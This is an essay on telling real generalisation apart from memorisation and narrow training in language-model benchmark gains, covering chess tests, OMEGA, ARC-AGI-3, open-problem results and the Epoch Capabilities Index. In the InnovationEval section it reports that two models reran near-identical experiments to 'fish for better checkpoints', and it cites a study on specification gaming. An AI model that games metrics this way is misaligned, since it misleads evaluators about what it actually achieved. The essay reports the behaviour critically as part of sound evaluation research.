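Measuring deep generalisation requires problems unlike those in the training data, which researchers usually call "out of distribution". *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses the term for a test whose items come from a different probability distribution than the training items.

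Almost any test of a language model uses problems that differ from the training data in some way. Even a newly written school arithmetic problem comes from a slightly different distribution than the old ones, and nobody outside the company that trained the model knows the training distribution. Describing problems as "unlike the training data" is informative only when the evaluator states which data they differ from and how.

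### Unlike which data, and in what respect

Suppose a model has practised on thousands of questions with a single discount, like the one about the £84 coat. An evaluator could then ask it questions of a kind missing from the practice data: one about a coat with nine successive discounts, one about a coat whose discount the model must first work out from a probability problem, or the puzzle about whether a price can return to its starting value through 30% rises and cuts. The nine discounts only require the model to repeat the familiar method without a mistake, while the puzzle requires a different kind of argument.

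Whether a problem is unlike the training data also depends on which training data it is compared with. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on polynomials that can be solved by a standard search for fractional roots, then tested them on problems including x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, for which that search fails. The substitution x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic in t⁵. The training problems required no similar trick, but Abraham de Moivre solved this family of equations three centuries ago, and the model's pretraining text very probably covers it. A model that finds the substitution has gone beyond its recent training, but it may be recalling a method from pretraining rather than inventing one.

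Researchers have built such tests in several ways, and each leaves something familiar to the model:

| Kind of test | What is new | What may be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Graded novelty in one domain | The particular case | The rules and the usual methods |
| New combinations of skills | The combination | Each skill |
| Interactive puzzles with unstated rules | The rules and the goal | The basic concepts and the style of puzzle |
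| Unsolved problems | The answer | The methods and the field |
| Models trained on text up to a past date | Later discoveries | Everything written before that date |

Measuring a gain also requires an older model's score in the same harness, which many of the published results lack.

### Chess positions of graded familiarity

Players have studied chess openings exhaustively, but there are roughly 10⁴³ possible positions, so most games leave known positions behind after a few moves. Pleiss and colleagues used this to grade how familiar positions were without access to any model's training data. They made three sets of 500 positions. The familiar ones each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the intermediate set, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarded any final position that was in the database. For the unfamiliar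 set, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, which gives legal positions that would hardly ever arise in a game.

Each model had to name the strongest move, and a chess engine calculated how much worse its move was than the best one, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The maximum loss was 1,000 centipawns, which was also the penalty for an illegal move. The GPT figures below are calculated from the averages and percentage changes that Pleiss and colleagues report. All the models used their lowest reasoning setting, except in the row for moderate reasoning.

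| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 584 | 852 | 987 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 171 | 552 | 898 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 434 | 830 |

The share of a gain that carries over to unfamiliar chess positions depends on the scale, as it does with percentage points and logits. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average loss fell by about 120 centipawns on familiar positions and 51 on unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar gain was 43% of the familiar one. As a percentage of GPT-4o's level, the loss fell by 70% on familiar positions and 6% on unfamiliar ones, a ratio of 8%.

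Pleiss and colleagues also found that each generation brought a smaller improvement than the last, especially on unfamiliar positions. But they compared only three GPT generations, which is too few to establish a trend, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old.

More reasoning reduced the loss by 77% on familiar positions, 85% on intermediate ones and 65% on unfamiliar ones. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, partly because the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar loss rose from 16 to 25. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between the two losses shrank from about 795 to 287 centipawns, and the largest relative improvement was on intermediate positions, which were absent from the database.

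Illegal moves are better evidence of poor generalisation, because the rules are the same in every position. Gemini's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% on familiar positions to 51.6% on unfamiliar ones, and Claude's rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. Part of this rise may still reflect difficulty, because a random arrangement can leave the player in check, when most moves are illegal. Across the three sets, nearly half of Claude's "illegal" moves were answers in invalid notation, although the overall pattern also held when Pleiss and colleagues read the moves in a second notation. They propose comparing rare positions with common ones that match them in material and number of legal moves, which would separate novelty from difficulty much better.

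### Harder versions, new combinations and new methods

In the OMEGA experiments, the data used in the last stage of training is known exactly. Sun and colleagues wrote 40 templates that a program uses to generate mathematics problems and their answers. For each experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 of these problems. They then tested it on new problems of the same kind and on problems that differed in one of three ways, based on the philosopher Margaret Boden's classification of creativity.

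The exploratory axis covers harder versions of a familiar problem, such as counting rectangles inside a twelve-sided figure after practising on an eight-sided one. Dziri (2025), in a summary also titled *OMEGA*, reports an average gain of 38 points on familiar problems and 19 on harder ones, so about half the gain carried over. That share varied widely by type of problem. On logic grid puzzles, the model gained 61 points at the practised level and 53 on harder puzzles, but in geometry it gained 31 points at the practised level and 8 on harder problems.

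Training on easier problems also stopped helping as the test problems got harder. On greatest common divisor problems, training on difficulty levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3%, even when the training covered levels 1 to 4.

For the compositional axis, the model practised two skills separately and was then tested on problems that required both. It improved by nearly 70 points at one of the separate skills, counting shapes in rotated polygons, but accuracy on the combined problems usually rose by 6 points or less. For instance, practice at finding common divisors of integers and roots of polynomials did not teach it to find common divisors of polynomials. Two pairs of skills produced larger gains, of 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one of the skills in those pairs with a related one, the gains shrank substantially,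 so they seem to have depended on practising the particular skills required.

Problems on the transformative axis resemble the practice problems but need a different method, like the fifth-degree equation above. In most settings, accuracy on them stayed close to zero after training. In one, it rose by 10 points, but the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on some easy variants. In another, about the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy by 56 points on familiar problems but lowered it by 30 points, from 70%, on those that needed a new method. Narrow training can therefore weaken an ability the model already had, and the score on the practised kind of problem won't show the loss.

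These results come from short training runs on small models, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The test design will stay useful for longer than the results. A developer could generate new problems from such templates and train copies of its old and new models on the same 1,000 examples. Comparing their scores along each axis would show whether the new model generalises further from those examples than the old one.

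### Puzzles with unstated rules

The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system solves puzzles it has never seen. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out.

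Frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out (Pleiss and colleagues). In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a second harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% in the same kind of harness as the second, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The top score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, which uses hidden puzzles, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

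Some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of retaining reasoning and condensing histories for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six with the new settings. This gain didn't come from training, since the model wasn't retrained. But GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% without those settings, so most of the rise from below 1% came from better models, unless ARC Prize had improved its standard harness in the meantime.

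It is harder to tell how much of that improvement comes from narrow training. Memorised solutions don't help with hidden games, but anyone can play the public ones, and a developer could generate thousands of similar games for reinforcement learning. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* shows how much practice could achieve on the first version. He trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles, including the evaluation puzzles with their answers hidden. It scored 44%. Each puzzle has its own rule, but Vakde points out that every concept in the evaluation set also occurs in the training set. The same approach scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2, so familiarity with the concepts helped much less there.

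Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest system that did much of its learning during the test. In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the agents tried short sequences of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, while the model's weights stayed fixed. The benchmark is meant to test whether a system can work out an unknown game in this way. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with a compressed open model and no internet access. However, one of the submissions chosen for each contest used weights from earlier reinforcement learning on recorded agent runs, and Frieder credits the results to a combination of many design and training choices. Giving GPT-6 Astra and an older model the same practice on newly generated games would show how much of the newer model's lead depends on experience with this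 kind of puzzle.

### Problems nobody had solved

A model that solves an open problem can't have memorised the answer, because nobody had written one down. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

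A counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable has shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was that a map made of polynomials can always be reversed by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. One can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that this one is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute-force search.

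These results also come close to ruling out near-duplicate matching. If the training data had contained an equivalent problem with its solution, the conjecture would effectively have been settled already. Occasionally a published theorem does imply the answer to an open problem without anyone having noticed, but finding that connection is also an achievement.

Narrow training is a more plausible explanation. Developers train models intensively on mathematics, and a model could use methods from its training data to prove something new without getting better at unrelated work.

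The famous successes also don't show how often models fail. The best evidence on that is OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on October 6, 2026. The manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

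A success rate of 9% is much more informative than a list of successes. If the model had tried ten million problems, a few hundred successes could have been luck. But it tried 4,000, mostly with one prompt each, so it must have been able to do research mathematics fairly regularly. The 3,600 or so failures are weak evidence against deep generalisation, because human mathematicians hadn't solved those problems either.

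The rate still depends on how OpenAI chose the problems. A list of neglected questions would be easier than a list of famous ones, and "progress" can mean much less than a solution. The rate also doesn't measure how many of the proofs needed an unfamiliar method. Mathematicians in each field could classify the proofs, preferably without knowing which model produced each one.

To measure a gain, one would also have to give an older model the same 4,000 problems. If the older model had made progress on 50 of them, the new model's gain would be 8 percentage points. If it had made progress on 300, the gain would be less than 2 points.

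Open problems can also help interpret ordinary benchmark results. On tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest level, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and GPT-5.5 later reached about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The new theorems make it much more believable that most of this rise came from better mathematical ability rather than leaked questions, though they don't establish how many of the 65 or more points did.

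### Discoveries later than the training data

Training a model only on text from before a discovery also ensures that the discovery is new to it. The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The examiners would already know the answer, unlike with an open problem, and the model couldn't have learned the methods from later textbooks.

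This test would be hard to run in practice. Much less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so a model's failure might only reflect a lack of data. Misdated scans, or old books with modern introductions, could reveal the answer. The wording of the question could also reveal it, since a request for a theory in which mass curves space and time already contains much of Einstein's idea.

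Every ordinary model has a date limit as well, because its training data stops at some point. The research group Epoch AI made use of this for a test called InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarise. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access, and the task of inventing a training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. The measure was:

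share recovered = agent's improvement over the baseline / SDPO's improvement over the baseline

Sol recovered 15%, or 35% on a generous assessment that ignores how much its method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye excluded improvements obtained this way.

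In a later part of the study, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which were trained on more recent data, showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra did best of all the models by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one, so a low score can't be attributed to a lack of deep generalisation alone. Owen and Bye also think Astra's lead over Sol is mostly due to memorisation, which shows how quickly a test of this kind goes out of date.

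The study used only one target, a method that worked well enough to be published. Most human research ideas don't work that well, and no human team attempted the task under the same conditions. If projects like this succeeded as often as OpenAI's mathematics attempts, two attempts would both fail about 82% of the time. The mathematics and InnovationEval results therefore conflict less than they seem to.

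Other evidence on AI research is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Newer models have done better on a narrower task, training a small image classifier as fast as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule. Fable introduced new changes to a leading solution that the older models could not improve.

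Performance scores can also hide original work that fails. *InnoGym*, a benchmark of 18 engineering and science tasks, measures improvement over the best known solution separately from the novelty of the method. Some agents found novel approaches but didn't make them work reliably enough to improve much on existing results. This is a reason for evaluators to examine an agent's method as well as its score.

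### Does a new combination of known techniques count?

People who accept all these results can still disagree about whether they show deep generalisation. A sceptic can argue that a model which proves a new theorem with known techniques is searching a very large collection of existing methods and cannot go beyond them. If so, we should expect models to produce many new theorems but few new fields of mathematics. A forecaster who counts the theorems as deep generalisation would then overestimate how well models will do in areas where nobody has yet developed the methods.

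One objection is that this standard excludes most human discoveries. By 1911, Einstein had already published the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and Ricci and Levi-Civita had published the mathematics that general relativity uses. Passing Hassabis's test would therefore also require a new combination of existing ideas, though a remarkable one. A library of 1,000 techniques contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three, far too many to learn by example, and for most hard problems the difficulty is finding the right set.

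OMEGA supports this reply. Training the model on two skills separately raised its scores on each skill but mostly not on problems that required both, which suggests that having two skills does not automatically enable a model to combine them.

But the sceptic can accept that combining techniques is a skill and still doubt that it is a general one. A frontier model has been trained on an enormous number of mathematical problems with checkable answers, so it may have become very good at combining mathematical techniques without getting better at combining ideas in other fields. GPT-5.6 Sol's record is consistent with that view, since it solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, but recovered only 15% of SDPO's gain. One failure in machine learning is weak evidence, though, especially when part of the difficulty was in running the experiments.

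Deep generalisation, as defined here, requires new problems, but not every technique has to be new. A solution should therefore count if it combines known techniques in a way that no training problem required. The sceptic doubts how far the improvement spreads, which an evaluator can test by looking for gains on new combinations in fields where the model had little practice. Proofs of a hundred new theorems are not necessarily a hundred independent signs of general ability, because they could all depend on the same skill.

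### Does it matter if developers can train on most tasks?

Some people think it matters little in practice whether a benchmark gain comes from memorisation, narrow training or real generalisation. If a model performs badly at something useful, its developer can collect examples, build an automatic grader and train on the task. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to almost perfect in about six months, and a customer with a similar problem wouldn't care whether the model had solved it through practice or deep generalisation.

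Chess provides a stronger argument for this view. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned only by playing against itself, also took Pleiss and colleagues' test. Its average loss was at most 54 centipawns on any of the three sets of positions, against 299 on the unfamiliar set for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. Random arrangements of pieces must have been rare or absent in its own games, so very narrow practice was enough for it to deal with unfamiliar cases within its domain. (The program also searches ahead for up to two seconds per move, which helps.)

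Most work is harder for a computer to practise than chess, which has fixed rules, a clear winner and as many games as the computer can play. Epoch AI also tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges them by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, though two of them lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

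However, these results don't show that a lack of deep generalisation is to blame, because ordinary office tasks resemble some of the training data. The tasks require models to gather context and use several tools, and developers could train on that too. But each new kind of work needs its own examples and grader, and the work may change before the training is finished. A model that generalises deeply would need less of this training, so AI would spread faster to less common jobs, even if training could eventually cover them all.

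Research is the hardest case for the view that training can cover everything, because nobody has the answers in advance. Mathematics is a partial exception, since a proof checker can verify a proof that no human has found, which lets a model practise on problems without known solutions. In machine learning, a model has to test an idea by using it in a training run. In Epoch's study, this took thousands of dollars of computing time, and chance differences between runs were large enough to make a useless method look like an improvement.

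## Reading general ability from many benchmarks at once

Tests on unfamiliar problems take a long time to build, and each covers only one or two fields. Ordinary benchmarks together cover dozens of fields, and an evaluator can compare the results. If a new model beats its predecessor on tests of law, programming, chemistry and logic, better general ability is a natural explanation. If its score jumps on one test and hardly changes on the others, it may have memorised that test or been trained narrowly for it.

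To make this comparison, the evaluator needs to know how large a rise to expect on one benchmark given a rise on the others. A ten-point gain on one test may reflect no more improvement than a two-point gain on a harder one. Educational researchers developed item response theory to deal with a similar problem, comparing students who had sat different exams.

### Predicting one score from the others

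A common version of the theory gives the probability of a right answer as:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P(correct) is the probability that a given language model answers a given item correctly.
- θ (theta) is the language model's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success.
- a is the item's slope, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty.
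- exp is the exponential function.

A program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of results. No model has to take every test, as long as different models' tests overlap enough. The formula can be applied to whole benchmarks by treating each one as a single item and replacing the probability with the model's score.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the values for two real benchmarks, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and the first ARC-AGI test. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. Suppose an old model scores 39% and 25% on them, and a new one scores 59% and 72%. Solving the formula for ability gives:

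θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P)) / a

The new model's two scores both imply an ability of about 150, and the old model's both imply about 140. The evaluator can now predict both models' scores on the imaginary school mathematics benchmark, which we give a slope of 0.10 and a difficulty of 143. For the new model, a(θ − b) is 0.10 × 7 = 0.7, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^−0.7), or 67%.

| | Slope | Difficulty | Old model | New model |
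|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 145.4 | 39% | 59% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 145.4 | 25% | 72% |
| School mathematics, expected | 0.10 | 143 | 43% | 67% |
| School mathematics, actual | | | 45% | 80% |
| Surplus (points) | | | 2 | 13 |

The school mathematics score rose by 35 points, whereas a rise of 24 would have been consistent with the other two tests. The surplus gain of 11 points may come from memorisation, near-duplicate matching or narrow training.

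The evaluator should leave the suspect benchmark out when estimating ability. Otherwise its inflated score raises the estimate and hides part of the surplus.

Small surpluses mean little, because real scores scatter around the curve. Before looking at the data, Epoch AI assumes that scores on a typical benchmark have a standard deviation of about 10 points where the expected score is 50%. With that much scatter, the new model's 13-point surplus is only 1.4 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

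### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this formula to about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The same ability can produce very different scores on different benchmarks. In data published by Epoch AI, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 scored 78% on a mock AIME and 19% on private FrontierMath questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents the method as a way to forecast progress and detect sudden accelerations.

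A study of 65 language models used a related method, an item-response model with several kinds of ability, and chose the most informative questions to ask. After 16 answers from a language model, the method could predict its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. That is accurate enough to detect a benchmark score 20 points above its prediction, but not one 4 points above.

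According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Among models that don't reason this way, the top score rose by 6 points a year. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a rise of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months.

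Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record, 174, in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this is 5 points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra, and higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. They caution that it is a single data point.

Epoch's figures also depend on technical choices, such as how to treat scores of exactly 0% or 100%. The current method cannot handle these scores, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects to the effect of this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A score of 99.9% has odds of 999 to 1, while 99% has odds of 99 to 1, so the choice of cutoff can matter a lot for models that score near 100% on a test.

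### Rating what each question demands

The ECI measures how hard a benchmark is but not what makes it hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", which uses 18 scales to rate what each question demands. Eleven cover mental skills such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are volume, which reflects how long the task would take a competent person, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or online.

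GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 to 5 or above. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions rated at least as high on that scale as on any other, and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For knowledge of the natural sciences, Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly and has an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, whereas adding models or benchmarks to the ECI can shift every model's score.

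The ratings can also predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports an accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that gets 80% of questions right. Comparing pairs of questions, one the model gets right and one it gets wrong, is more informative. On unfamiliar tasks, the method gives the first a higher probability of success in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues found that the method beat predictions from embeddings or fine-tuned language models, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

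Atypicality is the most useful of the 18 scales for separating the sources of a gain. If a model does worse on unusual questions than on common ones with the same other demands, familiarity is probably helping it. But GPT-4o rates how unusual a question looks without searching any training data, so it may give a high rating to a strange puzzle that has leaked and a low rating to an ordinary-looking sum that is new.

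### Uneven abilities

A model can also have a surplus across a whole field. Epoch calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as the general one. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the models' results were:

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
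| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

(Astra's general score later rose to 169, after Epoch had updated its data and its statistical method.)

Astra's mathematics score is 4 points above its general score, which would raise its expected result on a benchmark with a slope of 0.10 from 50% to 60%. A few leaked questions are unlikely to raise scores across a whole field, so heavy training in mathematics and real mathematical ability are more plausible causes. The index can't distinguish between these two, because both would raise scores on all the mathematics tests.

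ADeLe gives a more detailed profile. Across 15 models, Microsoft found that newer ones generally did better, but not on every ability. Knowledge depended strongly on a model's size and training, while reasoning models were ahead in logic, abstraction and understanding other people's minds. Developers mostly train reasoning through RLVR on mathematics and code, so the lead in understanding other people's minds suggests that some of the gain carries over to quite different questions. However, the developers may have trained on social reasoning as well.

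An informal analysis using ADeLe found that models' ability profiles became more uneven during 2025, as we would expect from narrow training. It also found that growth in overall ability, after accelerating for years, had become closer to linear. ADeLe is designed to have no upper limit, but the published profiles predate the strongest models of late 2026.

An average or a label such as "reasoning" can hide this unevenness. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a hard one. A gain on one such test may therefore not predict a gain on the other, even without contamination.

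### When practice raises every score

All these methods treat a shared rise in benchmark scores as a gain in ability. But scores can rise together because training corpora have grown and now contain more equivalents of every benchmark's questions, or because developers train models for all the popular benchmarks at once. In either case, the common factor rises, and no single score is higher than the others would predict.

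The school mathematics example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the new model's real ability is 145, but practice for WeirdML and ARC-AGI has raised its scores on those two benchmarks to the levels expected at 150. A model with an ability of 145 should score 55% on the school mathematics benchmark, so the new model's 80% is 25 points too high. The evaluator, who expects 67% from a model at 150, finds a surplus of only 13 points.

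This problem is hard to avoid because Epoch AI looks for widely used benchmarks, which developers have the most reason to optimise for. Epoch acknowledges that the index will overestimate a model if its developer has optimised for certain benchmarks. It also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leading proprietary ones than they are.

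Even the faster growth since 2024 has more than one explanation. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in the top score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when laboratories turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. But from 2024 onwards, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, whose slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. Adding these tests to the index gave more weight to the skills that reinforcement learning improves most directly.

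Epoch AI found the same acceleration in METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index, but not in WeirdML. The agreement between the ECI and the first two is weaker support than it seems, because all three rely heavily on mathematics or software tasks that a program can grade, and developers can train models on similar tasks with RLVR.

A strong common factor therefore does not prove deep generalisation. The factor grew stronger when Zhang and colleagues gave every model equal practice, but this does not prove it either, because most of their models differed greatly in size.

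### Checking the factor against private and new tests

An evaluator can detect shared inflation by comparing two estimates of a model's ability, one from popular public benchmarks and one from tests that its developer could not have prepared for. Suppose a set of private tests has a slope of 0.10 and a difficulty of 145. A new model with a public ability of 150 should score 62% on them. If it scores 50%, its private ability is 145. If the old model's ability is 140 on both sets, only half of the apparent 10-point rise in ability carried over to the private tests.

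The program has to estimate the private tests' difficulty from models that were not trained specifically for the public tests. If every model in the data had been trained for the public tests equally, they would all score lower than expected on the private ones, and the program would attribute this to the private tests being harder. Models trained before the public benchmarks existed are a good reference, provided the private questions are not too hard for them.

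Practising a test format helps a model even with private questions in that format. To expose narrow training, evaluators therefore need private tests of a new kind, preferably several from unrelated fields, because a shortfall on only one might just mean that the model is weak in that field.

New tests are most useful in the first weeks after release, before developers can train for them, but only if models can already solve some of the tasks. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the frontier models' scores were too close to zero to tell the models apart or to compare with a prediction. By the time GPT-6 Astra had nearly mastered the test, its developer had had time to prepare for it.

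Private questions can also leak during testing, because outsiders usually have to send them to the developer's servers to test a closed model. An evaluator can limit the damage by using each set of questions only once, or by getting the developer to agree not to keep them.

### Measuring ability without equal units

Epoch AI describes the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics object that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. The size of an ECI point follows from the assumption that scores on every benchmark rise with capability along the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness.

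They have a good case, because we can't tell from benchmark results alone which ability scale is right. If we replace every ability θ with e^(θ/10) and redraw the curves to match, the predicted scores stay exactly the same, but the rise from 140 to 150 becomes about 55 times as large as the rise from 100 to 110.

METR's time horizon spaces models differently from Epoch AI's ECI. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. In minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the two models scored 150 and 155, a fairly ordinary step.

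So a claim that general ability is growing twice as fast as before is true only on a particular scale. The same applies to a claim that half of a rise in ability came from practice, as in the example with private tests. Surpluses are safer because they are differences between actual and predicted scores on a real benchmark, and stretching the ability scale doesn't change those predictions. They still depend on how well the curve fits that benchmark.

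Rankings don't depend on equal units either. If a new model beats the old one on all of ten private tests in different fields, it has very probably improved in general. If the two models were equally good and the tests were independent, the new one would win all ten about once in a thousand times. Winning all ten doesn't show how much the model has improved, and it is weaker evidence of general improvement if the tests are related.

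How models rank can still depend on which benchmarks an index includes. Bogaart and colleagues give a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but that figure covers only uncertainty within Epoch's statistical model, not the choice of benchmarks. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a different order on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines a different set of tests. Astra scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points behind Fable 5.1. An evaluator can check how much the choice of benchmarks matters by leaving out one group of tests at a time and seeing whether the order changes.

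## Combining the measurements into shares

To divide a benchmark gain into parts, an evaluator needs several measurements of the same two models. In this invented example, the evaluator has full access to both models, including their training data. The new model scores 80% on a public benchmark and the old one scores 50%, with the same prompts, tools and thinking budget. The evaluator also tests both models on fresh items, then tests them again after giving both the same practice.

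| Test | Old model | New model | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public items | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Fresh items of equal difficulty | 48% | 72% | 24 points |
| Fresh items, after equal practice | 66% | 76% | 10 points |
| Control benchmark, after equal practice | 41% | 48% | 7 points |

### From scores to parts

Memorisation is the public gain minus the fresh gain, 30 − 24 = 6 points. This assumes that the fresh items are as hard as the public ones for both models, and that the developer didn't choose the new model because of a lucky result on the public items. It also assumes that near-duplicates helped equally on both sets, which is probably false. When Spiesberger and colleagues mixed a small share of duplicates into ordinary training data, held-out items benefited only two thirds to three quarters as much as seen items. If near-duplicates added 4 to 9 points on the fresh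 items, and every public item had one in the training data, they would have added about 1 to 4 points more on the public items. The subtraction would count those extra points as memorisation instead of near-duplicate matching.

Giving both models the same practice reduces the new model's lead on fresh items from 24 points to 10. The 14 points that disappear came from near-duplicate matching and narrow training combined. Memorised answers don't affect this step, because neither model has seen the fresh items. The 14-point figure is too low if the practice is too short, or too unlike the test, to make up for differences in earlier preparation. It is too high if the practice also taught the old model general skills that the new one already had, because this method counts all of the overlap between practice and general skills as practice, while a Shapley average would divide it.

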